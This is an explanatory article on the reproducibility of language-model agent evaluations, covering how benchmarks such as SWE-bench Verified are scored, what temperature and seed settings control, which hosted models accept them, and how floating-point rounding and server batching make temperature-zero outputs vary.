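# Reproducibility of LLM agent evaluations: deterministic decoding, fixed seeds and fair comparison between open-weight and closed API models

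## What an agent evaluation consists of and what it means to repeat one

A large language model is a program that continues text one token at a time, where a token is a short word or a piece of a longer one. The model uses the text so far to compute a score for every token that could come next. The surrounding software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A language-model agent combines such a model with software that lets it act over many steps, for instance by running commands, editing files or clicking through a website. In an agent evaluation, agents attempt a set of tasks (a benchmark) and are usually ranked by how many they complete. Companies use these rankings to choose models, and researchers treat them as evidence that a new method works.

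All of this assumes that a second evaluation would give much the same result as the first, but evaluators have no settled procedure for ensuring that. In January 2026 NIST, the US standards agency, opened a consultation on *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which describes consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible evaluation as "only beginning to emerge". Many papers rely on a few fixed settings. Whether these work depends on which part of an evaluation each setting affects, so this section first describes the parts.

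### From a bug report to a grade

SymPy is a Python library for symbolic mathematics. A user reported that its kernS function, which turns text into a mathematical expression, crashed on the input `(2*x)/(x-1)` because it used a variable before assigning it a value. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presents this bug as an example of a well-made test task. The SWE-bench Verified benchmark contains 500 such tasks, which OpenAI selected from the larger collection in *SWE-bench* (2023) with help from professional developers. Each task starts from a real bug report in one of 12 public Python projects, and a human programmer has already fixed each bug.

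The research group Epoch AI runs its own evaluations, and its methods page *SWE-bench Verified* describes how a model attempts a task of this kind. The model first receives a prompt containing the bug report, information about the project's code and the available tools, the token budget, and an instruction not to modify the tests. It responds with some reasoning and a tool call, which is text in an agreed format that specifies a tool and what to do with it, such as searching the code for "kernS".

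The model cannot execute anything itself, so a separate program called the scaffold carries out each tool call. The scaffold then adds the result and a reminder of the remaining budget to the conversation, and sends the whole conversation back to the model for the next step. Token use therefore grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. Epoch AI allows 2 million newly processed tokens per task, plus 20 million that the service can reread from a cache. An agent that exceeds either limit has to submit its files as they stand.

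The commands run in an environment, here a bare Linux container that holds the project and the other software it needs. Epoch AI disconnects the container from the network and deletes any project history from after the bug report, because it contains the human-written fix.

When the agent has finished, a grader runs two sets of tests that the agent never saw. The first set fails on the faulty code and must pass after the repair. For the kernS bug, it checks that the function returns 2x/(x−1) when given the string from the bug report. The second set passed before the repair and must still pass, in case the agent broke something else. The attempt counts as a success only if both sets pass, so the result of a long series of reasoning steps and commands is a single yes or no.

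The grader examines the code and ignores the conversation that led to it. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* makes the same distinction with a flight-booking agent. The agent may write that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. The guide also says that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the model and the scaffold together. The scaffold can have a very large effect on the score. OpenAI cites results for GPT-4 on an easier subset of SWE-bench that range from 2.7% with an early scaffold to 28.3% with a better one. Epoch AI overhauled its scaffold, environments and token limits in February 2026, and when it re-evaluated key models, their scores improved significantly.

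SWE-bench Verified has become less useful. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* explains that scores increasingly reflect how much of the benchmark a model saw in training. The benchmark's successors have the same components.

### Trials, runs and pass@1

One attempt by an agent at one task is a trial, and the full sequence of model outputs and environment responses in it is a trajectory. A run is one pass over the whole benchmark, with one trial per task. Ten runs of SWE-bench Verified therefore make 5,000 trials, ten for each task. (Usage varies, and some papers call a single attempt a run.)

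The standard score is pass@1, the probability that a single trial succeeds, averaged over tasks. Suppose an agent attempts three tasks ten times each, and solves one of them every time, another five times and the remaining one never. Its pass@1 is (1.0 + 0.5 + 0)/3, or 50%. No single run can show that figure. A run here has three trials, so it reports 33% or 67%, depending on how the middling task happens to go. In general, with N tasks, m trials per task and cᵢ successes on task i, the estimate is

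pass@1 = (1/N) · Σ (cᵢ/m),

which is the same as the average score of the m runs. A stricter measure, pass^k, is the probability that all of k trials at a task succeed, again averaged over tasks. An agent that succeeds in 75% of trials gets through three in a row only about 42% of the time.

The formula also gives a score when m = 1, and most papers report that score. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) describe a single run per task as standard practice in research papers, model releases and leaderboards. But when they ran coding agents repeatedly, the score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they used.

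### Three ways to reach a model

Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and run it, while a closed model is available only through a service that its developer or a licensed partner controls. Evaluators can access models by three routes, and the route matters at least as much for repeatability as whether the model is open-weight or closed.

An evaluator with enough hardware can run an open-weight model in an inference engine, the program that computes and returns tokens, such as vLLM. The evaluator can then choose the chips, engine version and numerical precision and keep them fixed. An evaluator who instead sends requests over the internet to the developer's API controls only the settings the API accepts. A third company can also host the model, which is common for open-weight models too large for a university's machines. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language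 Models* (2026), guidance from an international network of government AI evaluators, warns that different providers may serve the same model with materially different capabilities.

Studies mix these routes. Bjarnason and colleagues ran two open-weight models on their own vLLM installation and reached a third, also open-weight, through the API of its developer, Mistral. *GeoNatureAgent (GNA)* (2026), a benchmark of agents for geographic and environmental questions, evaluated nine models through a Google cloud service, the intermediary OpenRouter and Anthropic's own API. A table that compares open-weight models with closed ones therefore often compares serving arrangements too.

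### The same tokens, the same score, the same order

"Reproducible" has at least three meanings here. Output repeatability means that a second run produces the same tokens. Score repeatability means that the benchmark score stays within a stated margin of error. Ranking repeatability means that the models finish in the same order. Someone debugging an agent wants output repeatability, but someone choosing between two products may need only ranking repeatability.

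Take two invented agents, A and B, and a benchmark of 100 tasks. In the first run A solves 62 and B solves 60, and the evaluators state an error of 3 points either way. The second run could go like this:

| Second run | A | B | Same tokens? | Scores within 3 points? | A still ahead? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every trajectory differs | 62 | 60 | no | yes | yes |
| Every trajectory differs | 60 | 61 | no | yes | no |
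| Every trajectory differs, after repairs to a faulty environment | 70 | 67 | no | no | yes |
| Identical trajectories, stricter grading | 55 | 52 | yes | no | yes |
| Identical trajectories, a few verdicts reversed | 60 | 61 | yes | yes | no |

Two runs can differ in every trajectory and still get the same score because a task can be passed in many ways. One trial might repair kernS by assigning the variable earlier, another by moving the line that uses it, and the tests accept both. The agent may even solve a different set of 62 tasks. Identical trajectories can also get different scores if the grader is inconsistent. Many benchmarks use a second language model as the judge when no test can settle whether an answer is right, and that model can grade the same answer differently on two occasions.

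If the grader is a fixed program, however, identical tokens guarantee identical scores and an identical order, which is the appeal of reproducing the tokens. But doing so is difficult, and the table's top row shows that the score and order can be reproduced without it. An exact repeat also doesn't make a score accurate. If the three-task agent above were frozen so that it always failed the middling task, it would score 33% on every run.

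A small difference between two models' scores can also be due to chance. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) tested whether models use what their tools return. Grok-4.3 scored 86.33% and a sibling model 84.11%, but over 750 tasks that difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.23), and Soni groups the top models instead of ranking them. Tied best scores can be misleading too. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents in real business software, Claude Opus and Qwen each had a best score of 0.80 over three attempts at one expense-reimbursement task, but Qwen's scores varied so much that its best did not predict the others.

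### The usual recipe

*GNN-CB* (Hossen, Selim and colleagues, 2026) compares nine models with human participants on 18 programming competitions about graph neural networks, which are machine-learning models for network data. Its methods section is typical. The models decode at temperature zero "to ensure deterministic, reproducible outputs" wherever the provider's API exposes the setting. Every model receives the same frozen prompt template, with slots for each competition's files, and can reply with up to 10,000 tokens. If the resulting code crashes, the error message goes back to the model, up to five times. Each model gets one run, which the paper's discussion of future work calls a "single greedy run".

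Seven of the nine models answered through a script with the 10,000-token limit, while Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 Codex worked as autonomous agents within their own session budgets, which can be substantially larger. Hossen and colleagues nevertheless attribute differences in performance to the models' ability rather than the orchestration. They also report that closed models came closer to the best humans on average than open-weight ones, with Kimi k2.6 as an exception, and the recipe has to support both conclusions.

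The best-known decoding setting is the temperature, a number that divides the model's token scores before the software turns them into probabilities. Lower values make the highest-scoring token more likely. A temperature of zero requests greedy decoding, in which the software always takes that token. Soni sets it to zero to keep the records reproducible and to avoid confusing failures of tool use with random effects of sampling. Some APIs do not accept this setting, including those for GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5, according to *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026).

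The seed is the starting value of the random number generator used to pick tokens when the temperature is above zero. The same seed produces the same series of random numbers. Soni sets the seed to 42 where the API supports one. *LatentMD* (2026), a study of formatting errors, also uses 42 for the open-weight models it runs locally.

A common token limit keeps costs down and, at least nominally, gives every model the same space to work in. Soni allows 1,024 tokens, and *LatentMD* allows 7,168. The *LatentMD* limit is the most that would fit into the memory of one of the small models in the comparison, and it applies to GPT-4o and Claude as well.

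Giving every model the same prompt makes the comparison fairer. If one model's prompt were tuned more carefully than another's, the scores would partly reflect the tuning, so *GeoNatureAgent (GNA)* holds its prompt constant. But according to NAAIMES, constant prompts suit only some evaluations, and an evaluator who wants to know what a model is capable of may have to find a prompt that works for that model.

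The remaining setting is the single run, which is chosen mostly to save money. Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026), in *Belief-State Engine*, designed an agent study that needed about 100,000 API calls and could not afford it. They cut the number of episodes, ran one closed model, and dropped the planned repetition on an open-weight model, although they still cite that repetition as confirmation in their abstract. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026), which covers 1,800 episodes with one trial per condition and task, defends single runs on principle, arguing that at temperature zero they are as reproducible as closed APIs allow. But a second run is redundant only if the other settings make the agent deterministic; otherwise, a single run gives no sign of how far off its result is.

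*GeoNatureAgent (GNA)* departs from the recipe by setting the temperature to 1.0 and repeating its runs, arguing that temperature zero "overstates production stability", meaning that an agent in daily use will be less steady than the benchmark suggests. The disagreement is partly about aims, because the recipe has two, which are repeatable results and equal treatment of open-weight and closed models in comparisons. Which of these does it achieve, and what are its drawbacks?

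## What temperature and seed settings control, and which models accept them

Temperature and seed affect only how the surrounding software picks a token after the model has computed scores for the possible next tokens. They don't change those scores, which limits how much they can improve repeatability. Evaluators can no longer set them on many recent hosted models.

### From scores to probabilities

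A model's scores can be any numbers, positive or negative. The software turns them into probabilities with a formula called the softmax. If token i has the score zᵢ and T is the temperature, the token's probability is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T),

where exp is the exponential function and the sum runs over every token that could come next. Suppose a coding agent is about to write a command and only three tokens are plausible: `grep`, which searches files, with a score of 2; `cat`, which prints a file, with 1; and `ls`, which lists a folder, with 0.

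| Temperature | grep | cat | ls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| 0.5 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% |
| 0.1 | 99.995% | 0.005% | almost 0% |

Halving the temperature doubles every gap between the scaled scores, and the exponential function turns those gaps into probability ratios. If the unscaled score for `grep` is 1 higher than for `cat`, `grep` is 2.7 times as likely at a temperature of 1, 7.4 times as likely at 0.5, and about 22,000 times as likely at 0.1. A temperature of zero would make the formula divide by zero, so inference engines switch to greedy decoding.

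Using a low temperature instead of zero leaves the choice of token largely random when the top two scores are nearly equal. If `cat` had a score of 1.99, the software would pick it almost half the time at a temperature of 0.1.

Two other settings, top-k and top-p, remove unlikely tokens from the choice. Top-k keeps the k most likely tokens. Top-p keeps tokens in order of likelihood until their probabilities add up to at least p. Google says its models apply top-k first, then top-p, then temperature. Other engines may use a different order, so two evaluators can report identical settings and still sample differently. With top-p at 0.8 and temperature at 0.5, Google's order keeps `grep` and `cat`, which together have 91% of the probability before temperature is applied, and then picks `cat` about 12% of the time. If an engine applied temperature first, `grep` alone would exceed 80%, so top-p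 would remove `cat` too and the engine would pick `grep` every time.

### What a seed fixes

At any temperature above zero, the software needs a random number to pick the token. One method is to lay the probabilities end to end between 0 and 1. In the first row of the table, `grep` covers 0 to 0.665, `cat` covers 0.665 to 0.910, and `ls` covers the rest. If the random number is 0.70, the software picks `cat`. With the same seed, it gets 0.70 again at the same point and picks `cat` again.

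A fixed seed guarantees the same output only if the probabilities are the same both times. Suppose the seed produces a random draw of 0.6650. If `grep` has a probability of 0.6652, the software picks `grep`. If that probability is 0.6649 on a second request, the same draw picks `cat`.

Greedy decoding does not sample randomly, so a seed has no effect on it. Soni's combination of temperature zero and seed 42 is no more repeatable than temperature zero alone. Google's *Content generation parameters* includes the same redundant pair of settings in a sample request to Gemini 3.5 Flash, with temperature 0 and seed 5.

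Repeated trials need different seeds. If the engine and environment are perfectly repeatable, ten trials with seed 42 produce the same result ten times, and the last nine add no information about pass@1. The evaluator can record the seeds so that others can reuse them.

### Seeds on hosted services

OpenAI added a seed setting to its API in November 2023, initially for two models. The company said it would try to make sampling repeatable but did not guarantee it. Each response also included a fingerprint, a code identifying the model parameters and server configuration that produced it, so users could notice changes to either.

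OpenAI's *How to make your completions outputs consistent with the new seed parameter* (2023) demonstrates the parameter with requests for a short news item about a journey to Mars. Five requests without a seed, at a temperature of 0.7, produced five different items. Five more, with seed 123 and a temperature of zero, produced much more similar items, but only two were identical, even though all five had the same fingerprint. The lower temperature is a likelier cause of the improvement than the seed, which OpenAI credited, because a temperature of zero leaves no random draws for a seed to fix.

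Microsoft, which hosts OpenAI's models on Azure, tested the seed's effect in isolation in *Learn how to use reproducible output (preview)*, keeping the temperature at 0.7. Without a seed, three requests for a story about the beginning of the universe gave three different openings. With seed 42, two of the three were identical and the third diverged in its third sentence. Three requests are very few, but the results are consistent with a seed removing random draws as a source of variation and leaving the other sources in place. The outputs were also only 50 tokens long. Microsoft warns that responses generally become less repeatable as the permitted length grows, and an agent's trajectory can run to many thousands of tokens.

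Companies have given conflicting advice about temperature zero. Cohere's *Temperature* says that zero "will always yield the same output", while an older Anthropic API reference states that results will not be fully deterministic even at 0.0. Cohere's statement is correct for token selection, because temperature zero picks the same token whenever the scores are the same. OpenAI's Mars example supports Anthropic's statement for a hosted service as a whole.

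Using a constant seed to benchmark different models does not make the comparison fair, although OpenAI also recommended it for that purpose. The same random draw of 0.70 might select a useful command from one model's probabilities and a useless one from another's.

Users in *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, report that OpenAI has since deprecated the seed in Chat Completions, its older interface, and that the newer one, Responses, has no seed. This affects agents most because, according to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra can call tools only through Responses, so evaluators cannot set a seed for a tool-using agent built on these models.

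### Which models accept a temperature

The limits on temperature came with reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. In early 2025 the GitHub user MrJarnould reported in *CLI erroneously sends unsupported parameters (temperature/top_p) to the o3-mini model* that OpenAI's new o3-mini returned an error unless temperature and top-p were both 1. Some later OpenAI models, including GPT-5.4, accept other temperatures if the user turns reasoning off by setting the reasoning effort to "none". OpenAI's *Model guidance* still lists "none" as an effort level for GPT-5.6, but the option is no longer available for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol.

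Anthropic has gradually restricted the sampling settings its models accept. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepts temperature or top-p but not both, according to Anthropic's migration advice for that model. Claude Opus 4.7, released on 16 April 2026, returns an error for any non-default temperature, top-p or top-k, and Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) record the same rule for Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to omit all three settings.

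Schmalbach, a software developer, reports that Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite accept requests containing these settings but ignore the settings. Google announced that later generations would return an error for such requests.

Open-weight models are not automatically exempt. Moonshot AI's *Model Parameter Reference* lists the temperature of Kimi K2.6 as unmodifiable and fixes its top-p at 0.95. At the start of December 2026, the companies' rules for these models were as follows:

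| Model | What happens to a temperature setting | Source |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | Developers must leave it out | OpenAI |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Allowed only with reasoning off | OpenAI |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 (9 November 2026) | Developers should leave it out; some values return an error | Anthropic |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 (7 October 2026) | Can return an error | Anthropic |
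| Claude Sonnet 5 (30 June 2026), Opus 4.8 (28 May 2026), Opus 4.7 (16 April 2026) | Any value except the default returns an error | Anthropic |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | No error and no effect | Schmalbach |
| Kimi K2.6, through Moonshot AI's own API | Fixed by the company | Moonshot AI |

An evaluator who downloads an open-weight model and runs it in an inference engine can still choose any temperature and seed. Whether an evaluator can use the usual settings of temperature zero and a fixed seed therefore depends on how they access the model. For example, whether Hossen and colleagues could run Kimi K2.6 at temperature zero depended on which company served it.

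### Errors and silently dropped settings

If a request fails because it includes a temperature, the evaluator learns that the model cannot run at temperature zero and can report that. This happened when the code editor Cursor kept sending a temperature to Claude Opus 4.7 through Amazon's cloud. After a user complained, Cursor confirmed the bug in a forum thread, *Opus 4.7 not functioning on Bedrock because of Temperature deprecation / 400*.

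Other software discards the setting and processes the request without it. OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many companies' models through one interface, does this when a request to Claude Opus 4.7 contains a temperature. It does the same for Claude Sonnet 5, although Anthropic's own API would return an error for a temperature of zero.

This can make a methods section false without anyone noticing. For example, a researcher's script sends a temperature of zero to eight models through a router, but Claude runs at its default temperature. Because all eight models return results, the researcher reports that they all ran at temperature zero. If Claude's answers then vary more between runs than the other models' answers, readers will attribute the difference to the model rather than to its temperature setting.

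The scaffold can also drop the temperature setting. Agno, a framework for building agents, used to do this when the temperature for Claude was 0. Its code passed the temperature on only if Python treated the value as true, and Python treats 0 as false. Claude therefore ran at the API default, near 1.0, according to Agno's *honor temperature 0 on claude for deterministic output*. A temperature of 0.1 would have been passed on. The bug affected the value that evaluators choose for reproducibility, and checking the script would not have revealed it, because the script contained the correct number.

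Settings other than temperature can also be ignored. Until 22 June 2026, OpenRouter ignored its general reasoning-effort setting for Claude 4.6 and newer models, so the same script could produce a different amount of reasoning before and after that date.

An evaluator can catch many of these cases by sending a prompt with many possible answers, such as a request for a random animal, twenty times at temperature 0 and twenty times at temperature 1. If the answers vary as much at 0 as at 1, the setting is probably not reaching the model.

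### Fitting the models to the recipe

Researchers who want to use the same temperature for every model have had to compromise. One 2026 study turned off reasoning in GPT-5.4 so that the API would accept temperature zero, an option that GPT-6 Astra no longer offers. This makes the decoding settings match, but it changes the model far more than a different temperature would have. If the other models still reason, the researchers have put GPT-5.4 at a disadvantage. If none of them reason, the comparison is fair in that respect, but it no longer predicts which model is best with reasoning on, which is how people use them for difficult work.

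Another study from the same year ran one model at a temperature of 1.0 and the rest at 0.7. This kept every model's reasoning intact but made their randomness unequal. In the three-token example, the agent would choose `grep` 77% of the time at 0.7 and 67% at 1.0. A difference of that size can recur at every uncertain token, so the study cannot fairly compare how consistent the models are. The model at 1.0 might score lower on average because it makes more unlikely choices, or higher because its developer tuned it for that temperature.

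Hossen and colleagues' rule is to set temperature to zero wherever the API allows it, but Claude Opus 4.7 rejects that setting. Under such a rule, open-weight models tend to run at zero and the newest closed models at their defaults. More runs cannot then separate the effect of temperature from the difference between model types that the study is trying to measure.

### Whether greedy decoding is neutral

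There are good reasons to doubt that temperature zero is a neutral condition for comparing models, although all these compromises assume it is. Greedy decoding takes the most likely token at each step, which doesn't necessarily produce the most likely answer or measure how often a model succeeds.

Suppose a task depends on the agent's first decision. One model gives a 40% probability to an approach that fails and 30% to each of two approaches that work. A second model gives 60% to an approach that works and 40% to one that fails. At temperature 1, both models solve the task 60% of the time. Under greedy decoding, the first model always fails and the second always succeeds. Such cases may partly cancel out over a whole benchmark, but they are not guaranteed to.

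Greedy decoding can also damage the output. If a model's most likely continuation leads back to text it has already written, it may repeat the same continuation, because no random draw breaks the loop. Cohere tells developers that repetition is a sign that the temperature is too low. Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* strongly recommends leaving the temperature at 1.0, because the models' reasoning is optimised for that value. Lower settings may cause looping or worse performance, particularly on complex mathematical or reasoning tasks. The guide does not quantify the loss, but at least one agent has scored measurably lower at temperature zero.

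Default temperatures differ between developers and have changed over time. Moonshot AI sets a default of 0.0 for its older moonshot-v1 models, 0.6 for the Kimi K2 series and 1.0 for the K2 versions that reason before answering. Setting all three to zero keeps moonshot-v1 at its default but runs the K2 models at a temperature few customers would use.

The main argument for a common setting is that it prevents an evaluator from trying several temperatures for each model and keeping the ones that help a favourite. Using published recommendations also removes most of this risk, since the evaluator does not choose those either. But it gives some influence to developers, who have an interest in recommending settings that score well on benchmarks. An evaluator can limit that influence by using the default values that ordinary customers get.

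A temperature shared by all the models must also be one they all accept, and zero no longer meets that condition. The most widely supported value is 1.0, which *GeoNatureAgent (GNA)* uses. Google recommends it for Gemini 3, Anthropic's older API reference lists it as the default, and o3-mini accepted no other temperature. It is not neutral, since it is well above the Kimi K2 default. But results visibly vary at 1.0, which gives evaluators an obvious reason to repeat trials, whereas a single run looks sufficient at zero, even though OpenAI's example produced four different texts from five identical requests.

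## Why the same prompt at temperature zero can give different text

Those five requests used greedy decoding and the server's fingerprint never changed, so the texts could differ only if the model computed different scores from the same prompt. The usual reason is that computers round numbers as they add them, so the total can change with the order of the additions, which depends on how busy the server is.

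### Rounding and the order of addition

Computers usually store fractions as floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of significant digits. If a computer keeps only three significant digits, its total for 1000, 4 and 4 depends on the order in which it adds them. If it starts with 1000 + 4, it rounds 1004 to 1000, and then loses the second 4 in the same way. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, and then rounds 1008 to 1010.

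Language models commonly run in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with a precision of two to three decimal digits. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li et al., 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. In bfloat16, adding the two small numbers first gives 1.0078, but adding 0.0016 to 1 and then adding 0.0027 gives exactly 1. In the 32-bit format FP32, both orders give the same result, although order still affects some other sums.

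A model computes its token scores through many layers of such sums, often with thousands of terms each. Adding the terms of any of these sums in a different order can slightly change the final scores.

### When two tokens nearly tie

These small changes have no effect on the text when one token is well ahead of the rest, but they can when two scores are almost equal. Bfloat16 values between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, so an engine that stores its final scores in this format has to round anything between 20 and 20.125 to one of those two values. Suppose a coding agent is about to write either `grep` or `cat`, and the engine adds up the numbers in a different order on each of three attempts:

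| Attempt | grep before rounding | cat before rounding | grep after rounding | cat after rounding | Token picked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.07 | 20.05 | 20.125 | 20.000 | grep |
| 2 | 20.06 | 20.05 | 20.000 | 20.000 | depends on the engine's rule for ties |
| 3 | 20.06 | 20.07 | 20.000 | 20.125 | cat |

Neither score moves by more than 0.02 before rounding, but the agent ends up running a different command.

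Yuan and colleagues compared two answers to the same question at the token where they diverged. In one, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the other, the probabilities were 46.64% and 46.65%, and the model chose "have". The first pair corresponds to a score gap of 0.125, which is one bfloat16 step, and the second is practically a tie.

### How other people's requests change the sum

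Most language models run on GPUs, chips with many cores that work at the same time. A program called a kernel carries out each operation on the GPU, such as multiplying two matrices. Servers save money by processing requests from many users together in a batch, and the best way to divide the work among the cores depends on the batch size.

A large batch has enough separate sums to keep every core busy, so each core can compute whole sums by itself. A small batch would leave some cores idle, so the kernel may split each sum among several cores and then add the partial results. For example, one core adds eight numbers one after another, while two cores compute (a + b + c + d) + (e + f + g + h), so the rounding happens at different points.

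If a colleague starts a second evaluation on the same server, the batch grows. The kernel may then stop splitting its sums, and the score for `grep` may round down instead of up. The engine lacks batch invariance, which means that a request's numerical results can depend on which other requests are processed with it. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Horace He, September 2025) demonstrates this with one matrix multiplication. A row of numbers gives one result when the GPU processes it alone and another when it is the first of 2,048 rows, although mathematically the other rows should not affect it.

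A request's history can also change the output, especially for agents. Engines read a prompt many tokens at a time but write their output one token at a time, and they cache intermediate results to avoid processing the same text again. When an agent takes its next step, the server reuses the results it computed while writing if they are still in the cache. If it has discarded them to free memory, it recomputes them in bulk, which groups the additions differently, as Xin, Feng and colleagues explain in *Detent* (2026).

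Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, had Llama-3.1-8B write a response in the standard version of vLLM, then fed the same text back as a prompt and compared the scores at each position. The scores were identical in only 53 of 384 comparisons.

### Why thread timing is not the main cause

A common explanation for the different text is that parallel threads or cores finish in a random order. In this account, each core adds its result to a running total as soon as it is ready, so the order of addition and the rounding differ every time. Yuan and colleagues give this explanation, and Thinking Machines Lab quotes their passage to dispute it.

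Its first argument rests on an experiment in which a GPU repeatedly multiplied the same two matrices. All 1,000 results compared with the first were bitwise identical to it, even though the calculation used bfloat16 and many cores.

The second argument is that calculating token scores from a prompt typically involves no atomic adds, the instructions needed to add results in order of arrival. Instead, either one core completes a whole sum or the kernel combines the partial sums in a fixed order. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report on an open-weight model, likewise says atomic adds are a problem mainly in the part of training that calculates how to adjust the parameters.

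An engine that receives exactly the same set of requests gives the same answers. The answers vary because the number of other users varies, and no individual user can see or control that number. Thinking Machines Lab points out that services running on CPUs instead of GPUs have the same problem.

Even identical reruns sometimes differ. *Recency Is the Wrong Axis* (2026) traced one case to an attention kernel from Nvidia's cuDNN library on a GH200 chip. Reruns matched to the last bit at only 30% of positions, but matched at every position after the researchers disabled that kernel.

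Because the main cause is batching rather than timing, evaluators with their own server can remove much of the variation without replacing kernels. They can send one request at a time to an otherwise idle server, but this is slow for a benchmark with hundreds of tasks and many steps in each.

### From different text to different scores

Thinking Machines Lab tested the effect on a large open-weight model, Qwen3-235B. It sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, with 1,000 tokens per answer, and got 80 different texts. The most common one appeared 78 times. All the texts were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The 992 then diverged at later tokens where the top candidates were almost equally likely. With batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 texts were the same.

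Near ties are rare at any one token, but a long text has many opportunities for one. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) sent 350 requests to Llama-3.1-8B one at a time and then repeated them on a busy server. The two versions of an answer typically matched for hundreds of tokens before the first difference, and some matched for all 512. After the first difference, the two versions usually had almost no further run of matching tokens.

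On easy problems, few such differences change the answer. Xin and colleagues ran GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school mathematics problems, with greedy decoding at three levels of load in SGLang, another widely used inference engine. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the text changed on 790 problems but the final answer changed on only 33. For Llama-3.1-70B, the text changed on 484 and the answer on 16. Many of the changed answers cancelled out, so Qwen's accuracy stayed between 93.7% and 94.0%, and Llama's between 94.6% and 94.9%.

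Scores can vary much more on small, difficult benchmarks that require long answers. Yuan and colleagues ran four models on five mathematics and programming benchmarks in vLLM with greedy decoding. They tried every combination of two GPU types (L40S and A100), two or four GPUs, and batch sizes of 8, 16 and 32, which makes 12 set-ups. They then repeated all of this at different numerical precisions, including FP16, a 16-bit format somewhat more precise than bfloat16. For AIME'24, a set of 30 competition problems, the standard deviations across the 12 set-ups were as follows:

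| Model | Accuracy, bfloat16 | Accuracy, FP16 | Accuracy, FP32 | Answer length, bfloat16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.2 points | 5.7 points | 0 | 9,190 tokens |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.6 points | 6.0 points | 0 | 9,349 tokens |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.7 points | 0 | 0 | 211 tokens |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.9 points | 1.3 points | 0 | 119 tokens |

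The gap between the best and worst results was larger than the "up to 9% variation in accuracy" reported in the paper's abstract, which is a different measure. On the six A100 set-ups, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B solved between 11 and 16 of the 30 problems in bfloat16, or 36.7% to 53.3%. Each problem is worth 3.3 percentage points, so a few changed answers can produce a large spread. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, the same model's scores on those set-ups ranged from 85.4% to 88.6%.

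The number of GPUs matters because engines split a large model among them and then add up the partial results. The type also matters, since libraries choose different kernels for different chips. Yuan and colleagues found that the probability of the top token varied more with smaller batches, and slightly more on A100s than on L40S chips, but they found no clear trend in accuracy. An evaluator therefore can't correct for a different set-up by adding or subtracting a few points.

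### Higher precision as a remedy

Yuan and colleagues recommend FP32 for anyone who relies on a single greedy run. In bfloat16, nearly all of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's answers on MATH500 diverged somewhere across the 12 set-ups, compared with 2.2% or 5.8% in FP32 (the paper gives both figures). FP32 roughly doubles memory use and running time, so they also propose LayerCast, which stores the model's weights in bfloat16 and converts them to FP32 one layer at a time for the calculations. LayerCast needs 34% less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4% of answers diverged with it.

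With greedy decoding, both methods gave 13 correct answers out of 30 (43.3%) on AIME'24 in all six A100 set-ups. When Yuan and colleagues instead sampled at a temperature of 0.7 and averaged 64 runs, the same model scored about 54% in FP32, so the repeatable greedy score was about 11 points below its sampling average. They also recommend sampling repeatedly and reporting the average with error bars, and they prefer this approach when enough computing power is available.

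### Whether mixture-of-experts models are more sensitive

Many large models, including Qwen3-235B, are mixtures of experts. In these models, a router scores many sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token to the few with the highest scores. If two experts have nearly equal scores, their order could switch, just as it can for two nearly tied tokens, and the router would then send the token to a different expert.

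*Bayesian Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) found that small amounts of meaningless noise change the router's choices. The researchers added that noise deliberately, so they did not show that rounding errors are large enough to do the same. On GSM8K, load changed more of the mixture model's texts than of Llama's, but the two models also differ in size and training, so routing may not explain the gap. In a separate set of 26 tests in SGLang, Xin and colleagues found that changes in batching altered the mixture model's scores in five tests and Llama's in nine.

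### Making the kernels batch-invariant

Higher precision reduces rounding errors. Batch-invariant kernels instead make the errors the same every time by adding up each request's numbers in the same order, however requests are batched. Thinking Machines Lab had to change three operations to achieve this.

Normalisation rescales the numbers that represent each token, which requires summing their squares. The fix is to give each token's whole sum to one core, even if a small batch then leaves other cores idle. The operation is quick for small batches, so the slowdown may be tolerable.

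For matrix multiplication, the fix is to use one kernel configuration for every batch size and never split the sums. Thinking Machines Lab reported that this loses about 20% of the speed of Nvidia's standard library. Gond and colleagues measured a 63% loss with the same kernels on matrices from Llama-3.1-8B, so the loss evidently depends on the hardware and the size of the matrices.

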